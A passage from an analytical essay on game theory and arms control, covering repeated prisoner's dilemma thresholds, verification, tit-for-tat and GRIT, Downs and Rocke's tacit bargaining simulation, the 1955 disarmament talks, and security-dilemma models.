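With the payoffs above, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so a government that gives next year's payoff at least half the weight of this year's will hold back.

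The size of the payoffs now matters as well as their order. If the race were only slightly worse than mutual restraint, with P = 2.5, the requirement would rise to 0.8. If mutual restraint became more valuable, with R = 4, it would fall to 0.25.

Tit-for-tat threatens less. A holds back in the first round and then copies whatever B did in the round before. B can therefore arm once, hold back while A retaliates, and return to mutual restraint in the round after that. Over the two rounds that differ, B gets T + *d*S instead of R + *d*R, so cheating once does not pay if

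*d* ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Here that is 2/3, or about 0.67. B could also arm permanently, and it would then face the same punishment under tit-for-tat as under permanent retaliation, so *d* has to meet both conditions. A government with a *d* of 0.6 would be deterred by a threat of permanent retaliation but would cheat against tit-for-tat.

A's threat also has a weakness, because A may do better not to carry it out. Suppose both sides play tit-for-tat and B arms once. If A retaliates, it gets T now, but B then retaliates in turn and A gets S. If A forgives, it gets R twice. A is choosing between the same two sums as B was, so the patience that makes the threat effective (*d* above 0.67) also makes forgiving better for A than retaliating.

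Even when *d* is high enough, repetition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Suppose *d* is 0.8 and each state chooses between tit-for-tat and always arming. The table gives the total value of each choice.

| | B plays tit-for-tat | B always arms |
|---|---|---|
| A plays tit-for-tat | **15, 15** | 4, 9 |
| A always arms | 9, 4 | **5, 5** |

This is a stag hunt. Repetition removes the temptation to arm against a side that would reciprocate restraint, but trust is still a problem because each side will arm if it is confident enough that the other always will. Allowing other strategies adds many more equilibria, and the folk theorem implies that any proportion of mutual restraint, from none to all, can be stable. Two states may therefore disagree about which arrangement to settle on, and James Fearon has argued that a long future makes that bargaining harder.

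These formulas also explain Oye's advice to divide a reduction into instalments. Two states that disarm in one step play a single round, so *d* has no effect. Ten smaller steps make a repeated game, in which either side can stop if the other does. If both know that their dealings end with the tenth step, they are again tempted to cheat at that step, so instalments work best between states that expect to need each other's restraint afterwards.

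### What verification contributes

So far A has discovered B's arming after one round. Let *k* be the number of rounds B can arm before A responds, whether B is hiding a shipyard or an AI system that it has not released. B then gets T for *k* rounds and P from then on, and the condition for restraint becomes

*d*^*k* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The left side is the weight B gives to the round in which retaliation begins. The later that round comes, the more patient B must be to care about it.

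| Rounds before A responds | Lowest *d* that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

Retaliation after three rounds would deter a government with a *d* of 0.8, but retaliation after four would not. Verification helps by reducing *k*. Satellites, inspectors and compulsory notice of new ships shorten the time for which B can enjoy T, without changing what B wants or how patient it is. Quick detection is useless unless A can also respond quickly, because *k* includes the months A spends arguing about the evidence and restarting its own production.

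Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every violation. Suppose they have a chance *c* of catching B in each round in which it arms, and that A arms for good once B is caught. By arming once, B gains T − R = 2. If caught, it loses R − P = 2 in every later round, a loss worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) today. Cheating is not worthwhile if *c* is at least (1 − *d*)/*d*. For a government with a *d* of 0.9, this threshold is 1/9, so inspectors need to catch only about one violation in nine.

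That calculation assumes that a missed violation brings an advantage for only one round. If B could use a hidden programme to build a lasting lead, the payoffs in later rounds would change and A might no longer be able to retaliate effectively. Inspection also carries a risk that the formulas leave out, because showing inspectors where missiles are may help an enemy target them. Some governments that would accept a limit on their weapons therefore refuse the access needed to check it.

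### Tit-for-tat and GRIT

Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous in the early 1980s by inviting game theorists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played all the others, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat had the highest score, and it won again when Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 entrants. He attributed its success to four properties: it never defects first, it retaliates immediately against a defection, it resumes cooperation when the other side does, and other players can easily tell what it is doing.

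Later work has made tit-for-tat's wins in Axelrod's tournaments look less general. Nachbar noted that Axelrod's simulation restricted the available strategies so that no equilibrium of pure defection existed. In a tournament held for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, with rules close to the original ones, tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of fifty. The winner played tit-for-tat for six rounds to identify the type of program it faced, then switched to whatever did best against that type. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no strategy is best in every environment. The threshold formulas do not depend on the tournaments because they concern only whether a given rival gains by cheating.

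Tit-for-tat also cannot end a race that has already begun. If two states copy each other's last move and both armed last year, both will arm this year and every year after. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to break this pattern, called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT), in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports a talk to a Harvard disarmament group in which he found hope in the great powers' habit of answering each other's build-ups, because they might answer reductions too.

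Under GRIT, A announces a small concession, then carries it out without waiting for B to agree. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger A's security, but large and clear enough to convince B that something has changed. A takes a bigger step if B makes a comparable concession, and can reverse what it has done if B never does.

The two strategies differ most when B does nothing. Under tit-for-tat, A treats a round without restraint from B as a defection and arms in the next one. Under GRIT, A plans a series of concessions, so it continues for a while in case B has not noticed, does not believe what it sees or is still deciding. Small steps limit A's losses while it waits. In the example, holding back completely while B arms lowers A's payoff by 1 per round (P − S). If payoffs change in proportion to the size of the cut, a cut of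 one tenth lowers it by 0.1, and full mutual restraint would eventually give A 2 more per round than the race does. But B can accept these concessions without reciprocating, so A needs a limit on how long it will continue. Announcing each step makes it harder for B to mistake a concession for a budget cut or a technical delay.

The best-known example is the halt in nuclear testing. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet Union reciprocated, and that summer the two countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The Belfer Center regards this as a success for Osgood's method. It is hard to know how much the method added, because test-ban talks had begun in 1958 and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments only eight months before the announcement. The United States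 had also completed a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, so it gave up less by stopping than it would have a year earlier. The treaty left underground testing legal, and both sides went on building weapons.

### One misread move

Strict reciprocity works badly when states make mistakes. Suppose states A and B both play tit-for-tat and are holding back, but in round 3 B's intelligence service wrongly reports that A has armed.

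| Round | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Holds back | Holds back |
| 3 | Holds back (B sees arming) | Holds back |
| 4 | Holds back | Arms |
| 5 | Arms | Holds back |
| 6 | Holds back | Arms |

In round 4, B retaliates for something that did not happen. A copies this in round 5, B copies A in round 6, and they keep taking turns retaliating. Each averages 2.5 per round instead of 3. A second error can end the cycle or leave both sides arming continuously. If errors keep occurring, however rarely, two tit-for-tat players average (T + R + P + S)/4, or 2.25, in the long run, the same as if they chose at random. Permanent retaliation is even more fragile, because a single false report leads both sides to arm permanently.

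The misreading in the table was a problem of intelligence, but the same cycle follows if A's navy orders a ship without permission.

The obvious remedy is to forgive some of the rival's apparent violations. Let *g* be the probability that A overlooks one. This shortens the cycles, but it also makes cheating cheaper. If B arms once, it gains T − R, and A now retaliates with probability 1 − *g*. Cheating does not pay if

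*d* ≥ (T − R)/[(1 − *g*)(R − S)].

Overlooking a tenth of violations raises the required *d* from 0.67 to 0.74, and overlooking a fifth raises it to 0.83. At one third it reaches 1, so even a perfectly patient rival would no longer lose by cheating. One third is also the upper limit under Per Molander's formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces as the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). The encyclopedia gives 25% for these payoffs, which does not follow from the formula. The second term ensures that B cannot profit by arming in every round. If B does so anyway, overlooking a third of its moves reduces A's average payoff from 1 to 0.67.

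Another rule, tit-for-two-tats, retaliates only after two defections in a row. It beat ordinary tit-for-tat in a tournament where each move had a 10% chance of being altered. But a rival that understands the rule can arm every second round without facing retaliation. The rival would then average 4 points per round, and the forgiving side 1.5.

In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared generosity with contrition, in which a player that has defected by mistake accepts the retaliation without answering it. They found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to errors, and that contrite tit-for-tat was even better at restoring cooperation among players that had adapted. A contrite player still retaliates in full against deliberate cheating. Contrition suits a government whose navy has ordered an unauthorised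 ship, because the government knows it is at fault and can let the rival build one in reply. It would not have helped in the case shown in the table above, since A had done nothing wrong and so had no reason to accept punishment. A state worried about false reports needs generosity, a way to ask before it retaliates, or better intelligence.

### New weapons during the race

Repeated games usually assume that every round has the same payoffs, but new technology can change them. Majeski (1984), in *Arms races as iterated prisoner's dilemma games*, applied the repeated game to arms races, and in 1986 he examined technological innovation in races of uncertain length. Innovation matters for two reasons, which follow from the thresholds above.

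A promising new weapon raises T, the reward for being the only side to build it. If T rises from 5 to 9, permanent retaliation requires a *d* of 0.75 instead of 0.5. Tit-for-tat would require a *d* of 2, which is impossible, because B now gains 6 by cheating once and loses only 3 in the one round of punishment.

Innovation can also make future rounds count for less. Suppose a government would have a *d* of 0.95 in a stable rivalry, but each round brings a 10% chance of a breakthrough that ends the contest whatever the two sides have done. Its *d* falls to 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. With T back at 5, the threat of permanent retaliation would deter the government at delays of up to 13 rounds in the stable rivalry, but only up to 4 rounds when a breakthrough is possible. Verification therefore needs to be faster when technology changes quickly than when both sides keep buying the same ships.

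### More than two states

Oye names three conditions that affect cooperation: the payoff structure, the prospect of future dealings (the "shadow of the future") and the number of players. The formulas include the first two, with T, R, P and S representing the payoffs and *d* the shadow of the future, but they assume only two players.

The more states are involved, the harder it is to find terms that suit everyone. Oye contrasts the Cuban missile crisis, in which two governments had to cooperate, with the crisis of 1914, which required cooperation among many. A larger group is also more likely to include a government that cares little about the future, cannot tell what the others are doing or cannot control its own forces. If each state independently had a 90% chance of being able to practise reciprocity, the chance that all could do so would be 81% for two states, 59% for five and 35% for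 ten.

Retaliation also becomes less precise. When A arms to punish B, it also threatens C, which may arm in response even though it had kept to the agreement. Reciprocity can then spread the breakdown. But if no state retaliates for fear of this, each can cheat and leave the burden of restraint to the others.

Oye suggests shared rules that define a violation and let the group punish only the state responsible. During the Cold War, for example, a Western committee called CoCom kept a list of militarily useful goods that its members should not sell to the Soviet Union, so a member could export goods not on the list without provoking retaliation. But creating such rules itself takes a good deal of cooperation. A few states can instead make an agreement among themselves, but they usually gain less, and an outside state can undermine it. The naval agreement between Argentina and Chile gave neither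 country a way to restrain Brazil.

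## What should a state do when it does not know its rival's preferences?

The conditions for reciprocity assume that A knows B's payoffs, but governments usually have to guess them. In 1985 the physicist Richard Garwin proposed that the United States temporarily cut its nuclear forces by half. It would put half its strategic bombers in storage, send half its submarines to cruise in the Antarctic, and pile 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman missile silos. If the Soviet Union followed within six weeks, the cuts would become permanent. The merit of the offer depended on how likely the Soviet Union was to follow and how much the United States would lose if it did not.

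In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke cite Garwin's plan and use a computer simulation to compare ways of dealing with a rival whose motives are uncertain.

### When an offer is worth making

Suppose the payoffs are again T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, both states are arming, and A considers holding back for two rounds to see whether B follows. In the first round A loses P − S = 1 whatever B is like, because B has not yet seen the change. If B reciprocates, it holds back from the second round on, and A gains R − P = 2 in each round of mutual restraint. If B keeps building, A loses another 1 in the second round and then goes back to arming.

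With *n* rounds of mutual restraint, A gains 2*n* − 1 in total if B reciprocates and loses 2 if it does not. If *p* is the probability that B reciprocates, the offer pays when *p*(2*n* − 1) is greater than 2(1 − *p*), which means

*p* > 2/(2*n* + 1).

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a more dangerous weapon, with S = −8.

| Rounds of mutual restraint | Lowest *p* if S = 0 | Lowest *p* if S = −8 |
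|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | Never pays |
| 3 | 29% | Never pays |
| 10 | 10% | 62% |

A government can therefore be right to make an offer that its rival will probably refuse, if a refusal would do it little harm and an agreement would last. Two officials who agree about B's intentions may still disagree about the offer because they disagree about S.

### The simulated race

In Downs and Rocke's simulation, each side can increase or reduce its weapons by any amount, whereas the two-by-two games allow only arming or holding back. A side's payoff in each turn depends on both sides' new arms levels and its own previous level. The penalty for an increase contains a squared term, so a large build-up reduces the payoff disproportionately more than a small one. The squared term represents the difficulty that industry and the political system have with very rapid growth.

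Three of the payoff formula's four constants stay the same throughout (*b* = 1.0, *c* = 1.0 and *d* = 0.5, where *d* is not the discount factor of the earlier formulas). The fourth, *a*, is 6 in the base case and 3 in a "low-benefit" case. Downs and Rocke examined three parameters in all, changing one at a time from the base case, because testing every combination would have required readers to take in eight charts at once. Their design therefore cannot show whether two unfavourable conditions together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

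Each side has a best increase that does not depend on what the other builds. In a simplified, hypothetical example, suppose each weapon A adds raises A's payoff by 6, each weapon B adds lowers it by 6, and building *x* weapons in a turn lowers the builder's payoff by *x* + 0.5*x*². A's own build-up then adds 5*x* − 0.5*x*² to its payoff, which reaches a maximum of 12.5 at *x* = 5. If B also adds 5 weapons, A loses 30. A therefore gets 12.5 if only A builds (T), 0 if neither does (R), −17.5 if both do (P) and −30 if only B does (S), which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain and loss per weapon are only 3, the best increase falls to 2 and the payoffs become T = 2, R = 0, P = −4 and S = −6. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the race is slower and does less damage.

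The simulation begins with both sides already building at their best rate. Downs and Rocke acknowledge that this prevents the race from getting much worse, and they thought that starting at a lower rate would have made their conclusions stronger but harder to present. A government whose offer fails when both sides are already building at full speed is mostly left where it was, but a failed offer at the start of a rivalry might be followed by a much faster build-up.

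### Three kinds of rival

A does not know which of three strategies B is using. If B is reciprocating, it matches A's last increase or decrease. If B is using the strategy the article calls deadlock, it repeats its own last increase whatever A does. If B is reciprocating cautiously, it compares A's last move with its own move two turns ago, which is what A would have copied if A were reciprocating. If A has built at least that much, B copies A but does not go above its own best rate. If A has built less, B responds with a smaller concession by choosing an increase halfway between A's last move and its own.

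Suppose that both sides have been adding 5 weapons a turn, and that A cuts its increase to 3 and keeps it there.

| Turn | A | Reciprocal B | B that keeps building | Cautious B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.25 |

A cautious rival eventually matches most of A's cut if A keeps the cut in place. If A instead cuts for only one turn and then goes back to copying B, the two sides end up alternating between 4 and 5, and most of the benefit disappears. A cautious rival can therefore look much like a hostile one if A gives up too soon.

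These labels describe what B does, not how it ranks the outcomes. A rival with prisoner's dilemma preferences may also keep building if it expects A to tolerate the buildup. A would then see the same behaviour as from a true deadlock rival, although a credible threat to resume the race might work only on the rival with prisoner's dilemma preferences.

### The size of the first concession

Downs and Rocke looked for the best first concession by running the simulation with concessions of different sizes, separately for reciprocal and deadlock opponents. For each size, they calculated the change in A's payoff as a proportion of what A would have received without a concession.

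The hypothetical payoffs above show why size matters. If A builds *g* fewer weapons than its best rate, it gives up only 0.5*g*², because the last few weapons in a build-up are barely worth their cost. If B then makes the same cut, A gains 6*g*. Counting just one reply, the expected gain is

6*pg* − 0.5*g*².

The best cut is *g* = 6*p* weapons, up to the full 5, where *p* is the probability that B reciprocates. A government that sees a 10% chance of reciprocity should cut its build-up by 0.6 of a weapon, and one that sees a 50% chance should cut it by 3. Some concession is worth making at any probability above zero. Oye and Osgood recommended small steps because they limit the damage if B cheats. Small steps also make sense here because a state already building at its best rate loses almost nothing by slowing down slightly.

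This conclusion depends on B seeing the concession accurately. Downs and Rocke include a biased reading of the rival's moves in their analysis and cite psychological research on why such bias is common. In one study, Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly found that people tend to overestimate their own share of a joint effort. Two states with the same tendency would each think they had conceded more than the other.

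Suppose B overestimates A's build-up by a fixed number of weapons each turn. If that error is 1, B sees a cut of 2 as a cut of 1 and replies with a cut of 1. B makes no cut in reply when A's cut is no larger than the error.

| B's overestimate | Lowest *p* at which any concession pays | Size of the cut at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Just above 0 | Very small |
| 1 | 33% | 2 |
| 2 | 67% | 4 |
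| 3 | None | None |

Small gestures are the first to stop working. If both sides misread each other, they lose even the restraint they have already achieved. Two reciprocal states that have slowed to 2 weapons a turn will be back at 5 three turns later if each overcounts the other's weapons by one every turn. Downs and Rocke wrote that a larger bias than the one they used would make tacit bargaining "almost impossible", and that assuming a smaller one would be "historically naive". If they were right about the history, tacit bargaining usually takes place close to the point where it fails.

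Whether both sides know about the mistake also matters. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) conclude in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* that misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation if they are public but lead to conflict if they are private. The error in the table is private because A does not know that B has miscounted, so A mistakes B's small reply for reluctance. If B published its estimate of A's forces, A could at least see why the reply was small and correct the figure.

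### Choosing a strategy under uncertainty

Downs and Rocke then tested seven strategies for A against each of the three rivals. The strategies that involved punishment could make A build faster than its own best rate. Downs and Rocke drew a triangle in which each corner represents certainty about one kind of rival and each point inside represents a mixture of beliefs. At every point, they averaged each strategy's results against the three rivals, weighted by the probability of each rival, and marked which strategy had the best average.

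The hypothetical payoffs illustrate the method for three simple options. Each figure is A's gain compared with continuing the full build-up, again counting one reply.

| A's choice | B reciprocates | B keeps building | B reciprocates cautiously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep adding 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut by 2 | 10 | −2 | 4 |
| Stop building | 17.5 | −12.5 | 2.5 |

If A thinks the three rivals are equally likely, the cut of 2 is best, with an expected gain of 4 against 2.5 for stopping. If A gives reciprocity a 60% chance and each of the others 20%, stopping is best, with an expected gain of 8.5 against 6.4 for the cut. If A is 80% sure that B will keep building and gives each of the others 10%, stopping has an expected loss of 8 and the cut a loss of 0.2, so A should keep building. A moderate cut does reasonably well across a wide range of beliefs, which makes it attractive to a government whose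 advisers disagree about the rival.

But a real rival, unlike one that plays one of three fixed strategies, might mislead A by reciprocating for a few rounds in order to exploit it later. A project summary on Grantome, a research-grants database, lists bluffing, misinterpretation and leaders' time preferences among the complications that a theory of tacit bargaining has to handle. *Bad-faith cooperation* (2020) analyses a hostile state that cooperates at first to put off countermeasures. The deception benefits the hostile state, but it can also leave an impatient target better off than if it had known the truth from the beginning, because the early cooperation is real while it lasts. A could also look for a concession so costly that a hostile rival would not make it. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) examines this kind of reassurance.

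Downs and Rocke's *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990) also considers how states can maintain an arms agreement. Signing a treaty does not end A's uncertainty, because A must still decide how to react when its intelligence services report a violation.

Suppose A thinks there is a 5% chance that B is cheating. A's monitoring detects 90% of real violations but raises a false alarm 10% of the time when B complies. After one report of a violation, the probability that B is cheating is 32%. After a second, independent report, it is 81%. A would therefore usually be punishing a compliant partner if it retaliated after the first report, and would usually be overlooking a real violation if it ignored both.

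The United States faced a clearer case in 1983, when its satellites found the Soviet Union building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty but stayed in it, and later made the radar's removal a condition of a new strategic arms agreement. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

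### The disarmament talks of 1955

Evangelista studied a case in which scholars had misjudged the game for decades. In the mid-1950s a United Nations subcommittee of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada discussed a general disarmament treaty, and by May 1955 the two sides were close to agreement on its main terms. On 10 May the Soviet Union accepted Western ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million troops each for itself, the United States and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. It also offered to let inspectors work at ports, railway junctions and airfields. The American delegate, James Wadsworth, welcomed the Soviet acceptance of many Western ideas. But no treaty followed. At the Geneva summit in July, President Eisenhower proposed instead that the two countries open their skies to each other's reconnaissance aircraft, and in September the United States put a reservation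 on all its earlier disarmament positions.

Evangelista used declassified American documents to argue that the United States preferred a continued arms race to the treaty it had been negotiating, which made the game deadlock. On the public record, it looks like a prisoner's dilemma in which distrust prevented a deal that both sides wanted. He traced the argument inside the government through a National Security Council meeting on 19 May, a report a week later by Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's special assistant on disarmament, and replies from the Joint Chiefs of Staff on 16 June and the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, on 28 June, before the council met again on 30 June. In 1982 officials refused to declassify much of Wilson's memorandum, including passages that Evangelista quotes, and he obtained the full text only in July 1989.

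This is better evidence of preferences than the pattern of offers and refusals, because the officials were advising the president in secret and had little reason to posture for the Soviets. The evidence is weaker for Soviet intentions, where Evangelista had to rely on sources such as Khrushchev's taped reminiscences and the memoir of Arkady Shevchenko, a defector whose reliability on other matters critics had questioned. But deadlock preferences on either side are enough to prevent a deal on arms alone, so the diagnosis does not depend on whether the Soviet offer was sincere.

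Evangelista used the case to criticise two theories of cooperation. Tit-for-tat treats a state as a single actor and leaves out the domestic groups that press for more weapons. Osgood's GRIT concentrates on psychological barriers, such as Dulles's distrust of Soviet concessions. The Soviet Union's conciliatory steps in this period included signing a treaty on 15 May 1955 to withdraw its troops from Austria and announcing cuts in its army that year and the next. If misperception had been the main obstacle, such steps should have helped remove it. But others besides Dulles objected, and Evangelista points to the differences between Dulles's views and those of the Defense Department.

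In Evangelista's account, a state's preferences depend on which domestic coalition is in control. The US State and Defense departments set out their disagreements over arms control in a December 1954 paper. Soviet supporters of an agreement often had to tell domestic critics that the country was strong enough to negotiate, even when its weakness was a better reason to negotiate. Some Western analysts took these domestic arguments literally and wrongly concluded that Soviet leaders were confident, at a time when the nuclear balance heavily favoured the West.

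The failure to limit arms in these years has other explanations. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects to sorting international problems into different games and treats the arms competition of the early Cold War as a bargaining problem. Two states may both prefer some treaty to the race and still refuse the terms on offer, because each hopes the other will give way first. Coe and Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, emphasise the risk of monitoring instead, because inspections that prove compliance may also expose a state's forces to attack.

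The explanations imply different responses from a state that gets the terms it asked for. A state that is holding out should accept once it believes it cannot get better terms, and one worried about inspection should accept if the inspectors see less. A state with deadlock preferences should find new objections. The American reservation of September 1955, after the Soviet Union had accepted many Western terms, fits deadlock well. It could also fit a government that took the Soviet concessions as a sign that more would follow, so Evangelista's case depends heavily on the internal documents.

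### What can work under deadlock

If B has deadlock preferences, A cannot influence it through reciprocity. A has to change what B wants, or who decides what B wants, before it can expect a treaty to work.

One option is to pay B for restraint. Suppose B's payoffs are T = 10, P = 6, R = 2 and S = 0, and A would gain 7 by moving from the race to mutual restraint. If both measure payoffs in the same unit, such as money, B needs more than 4 to prefer mutual restraint, and A gains from paying anything less than 7. A payment of 5, made only while both hold back, raises B's R to 7 and leaves A better off by 2. But B's T is still 10, so the game has changed from deadlock to a prisoner's dilemma, and B would gain in the short run by cheating. A should therefore pay in instalments and stop if B arms. Under permanent retaliation, B will hold back if its discount factor is at least (10 − 7)/(10 − 6),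 or 0.75. If A gained only 3 from ending the race, no payment would leave both better off.

Groups inside B may also want different things. For example, B's army might value the race over mutual restraint by 6 points, while its treasury values restraint over the race by 4. If the two have equal influence, the army's preference prevails and B is in deadlock. If the army's share of influence falls to 35%, B prefers restraint overall (0.35 × 6 = 2.1 against 0.65 × 4 = 2.6). A modest change in domestic politics can therefore lead B to prefer restraint even after years of offers have failed to do so.

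This affects the advice to make a race so expensive that a deadlock rival gives up. An American build-up might have strengthened Soviet officials who complained about the cost of weapons, but it could just as easily have strengthened those who said the United States could not be trusted. Soviet moderates had to argue from strength, so pressure that made an agreement look like surrender could have weakened the people who wanted one. Whether a build-up helps depends on which group in the rival's government gains influence from it, which cannot be inferred from the order of the payoffs.

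A government can also cause deadlock itself, and it has more influence over its own coalition than over its rival's. *The Ratification Premium* (2018) examines whether hawkish leaders are better placed than dovish ones to get arms control treaties ratified, and finds that the two do differ, as is usually argued. Leaders can also win support through concessions. In 1963 the American Joint Chiefs backed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on condition that underground testing continued and the country stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests. In 2010 the Obama administration promised more than $80 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons facilities while it sought Senate approval of the New START treaty. Such bargains can turn opponents into supporters, but the concessions include some of the weapons activity that arms control is meant to limit.

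A state may reject an agreement because of a specific objection rather than a preference for racing. Evangelista notes that in the late 1980s the US Navy resisted the intrusive inspections needed to tell nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones. A government facing that objection could leave the missiles out of an agreement and still limit other weapons. Deadlock over one weapon or region need not prevent agreement on others. Four years after the 1955 talks failed, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases and nuclear explosions on a continent where neither had much to gain from arming.

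## Do talks, signals and firmness work differently in stag hunt and chicken?

A rival with deadlock preferences keeps arming whatever it expects A to do, but one with stag hunt or chicken preferences bases its choice on what it expects, so A may be able to influence it with words, concessions or threats. However, a stag hunt rival does what it expects A to do, while a chicken rival does the opposite, so a belief that restrains one makes the other arm.

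### How much confidence restraint requires

Let *q* again be one side's estimate of the probability that its rival will hold back. That side expects *q*R + (1 − *q*)S from holding back and *q*T + (1 − *q*)P from arming. The two are equal when

*q* = (P − S)/[(R − T) + (P − S)].

In a stag hunt, a side holds back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is above (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]. Here P − S is what it loses by holding back when the rival arms, and R − T is what it loses by arming when the rival holds back. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is 2/3. If better defences raise S to 1, the threshold falls to 1/2, and a government that is 60% sure its rival will hold back switches from arming to holding back.

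Jervis argues that cooperation becomes more likely when R or S rises and when T or P falls. In this example, changing any one of the four by 1 in that direction lowers the threshold to 1/2. But he thought fear of S was the main obstacle to cooperation. For example, a hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat today may chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions.

A state that can survive a rival's cheating can wait to see what the rival does. This in effect lets it move second, and a stag hunt is easy to solve when one side moves after the other. In Jervis's example, Britain after the Napoleonic Wars was protected by the sea, so it could ignore small wars and revolutions on the Continent until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it claimed a right to interfere in other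 states' affairs, which in turn threatened those states.

A can also raise B's S. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles, because Soviet leaders would then have less reason to fear a surprise attack. Jervis points out that A would lose some of its power to coerce B, and that B may use its new safety as a shield for aggression elsewhere.

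### Cheap defence and recognisable weapons

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. Jervis, who developed the idea, uses it for situations where many of the measures that make one state safer make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its trade, but that navy could also seize German colonies and merchant ships. The severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether an observer can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence.

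Defence has the advantage when holding territory is easier than taking it. In an arms race, the practical question is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose A spends 10 on new forces and B can restore its own security by spending 6. A then needs 3.6 to restore its security, B needs about 2.2, and the reactions die away after A has spent about 16 in total and B about 9. If each reaction had to be 20% larger than the one before, they would never die away. Cheap defence also raises S, because a state that has held back can still protect itself, and so it lowers the confidence that restraint requires. (A rival that wants to keep a fixed ability to attack may still buy more weapons in response, as Downs and colleagues' elasticity example showed.)

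Recognisable weapons change the estimate *q*, not the threshold. If A builds only forts and fixed guns, B can see that A is not preparing an invasion. If A starts buying mobile heavy artillery, B has time to respond. The Washington naval agreements used geography in a similar way. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than America's, and in return the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. This would make it hard for Japan to fight far from home and for an American fleet to cross the ocean and attack Japan.

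Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the wars disagreed about whether offensive and defensive weapons could be distinguished. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga thought the answer depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that some cases were clear even if the boundary was blurred. Jervis mostly agrees with Simon but gives cases in which defenses make offensive action easier. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover its troops, and in 1936 the German foreign minister expected that fortifying the border with France would give Germany a freer hand in central Europe.

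The two variables combine in four ways.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Peaceful states have to arm like aggressors and cannot recognise one another. | Each side's weapons still worry the other, but both can be safe with modest forces. |
| **Weapons are distinguishable** | An aggressor could win, but its purchases give warning. Peaceful states may find defence too expensive. | Each side can protect itself without threatening the other, and the dilemma almost disappears. |

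Jervis's account of Europe before 1914 belongs in the top left cell. Governments expected short wars that the attacker would win, and their weapons did not reveal their intentions. Trenches and machine guns then showed that defence had been much stronger than they believed. This limits how far a government can rely on the table, because its choices depend on its beliefs about the next war, which may be wrong.

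Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". When neither side can protect its cities, a weapon that can only retaliate is defensive, and one that could destroy the other side's missiles is offensive. In 1978 Jervis thought submarine-launched missiles were close to ideal defensive weapons, because they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and could not easily attack one another. Each side could build as many as it liked without forcing the other to respond. That argument is weaker now, because the American Trident II missile, in service since 1990, is accurate enough to threaten protected silos.

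### How a small fear spreads

Jervis attributed the spiral of arming partly to leaders who did not understand it, but Baliga and Sjöström showed in their 2004 model that it can also occur when leaders understand it perfectly.

In the model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. A government that builds pays a cost *c*, which only it knows and which may be political or moral as well as financial. It gains a further *μ* if it alone builds, and loses *d* if only its rival does. So R = 0, T = *μ* − *c*, P = −*c* and S = −*d*, with *d* larger than any possible cost. A government whose cost is below *μ* has prisoner's dilemma preferences and always builds. Any other government has stag hunt preferences. If *p* is the chance that the rival builds, a government builds when

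*c* ≤ (1 − *p*)*μ* + *pd*.

Suppose that all costs from 0 to 10 are equally likely, *d* is 12 and *μ* is 0.5. Only 5% of governments always build. But a government with a cost of 1 faces at least a 5% chance of losing 12, which is enough to make it build too. Governments with slightly higher costs know this, so they also build, and the same reasoning then applies to governments with still higher costs.

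| Step in the reasoning | Governments that build have costs below | Chance that a rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.08 | 11% |
| 3 | 1.74 | 17% |
| 5 | 3.37 | 34% |
| 8 | 6.86 | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% |

All this happens in the governments' heads before either has built anything, and both then build for certain.

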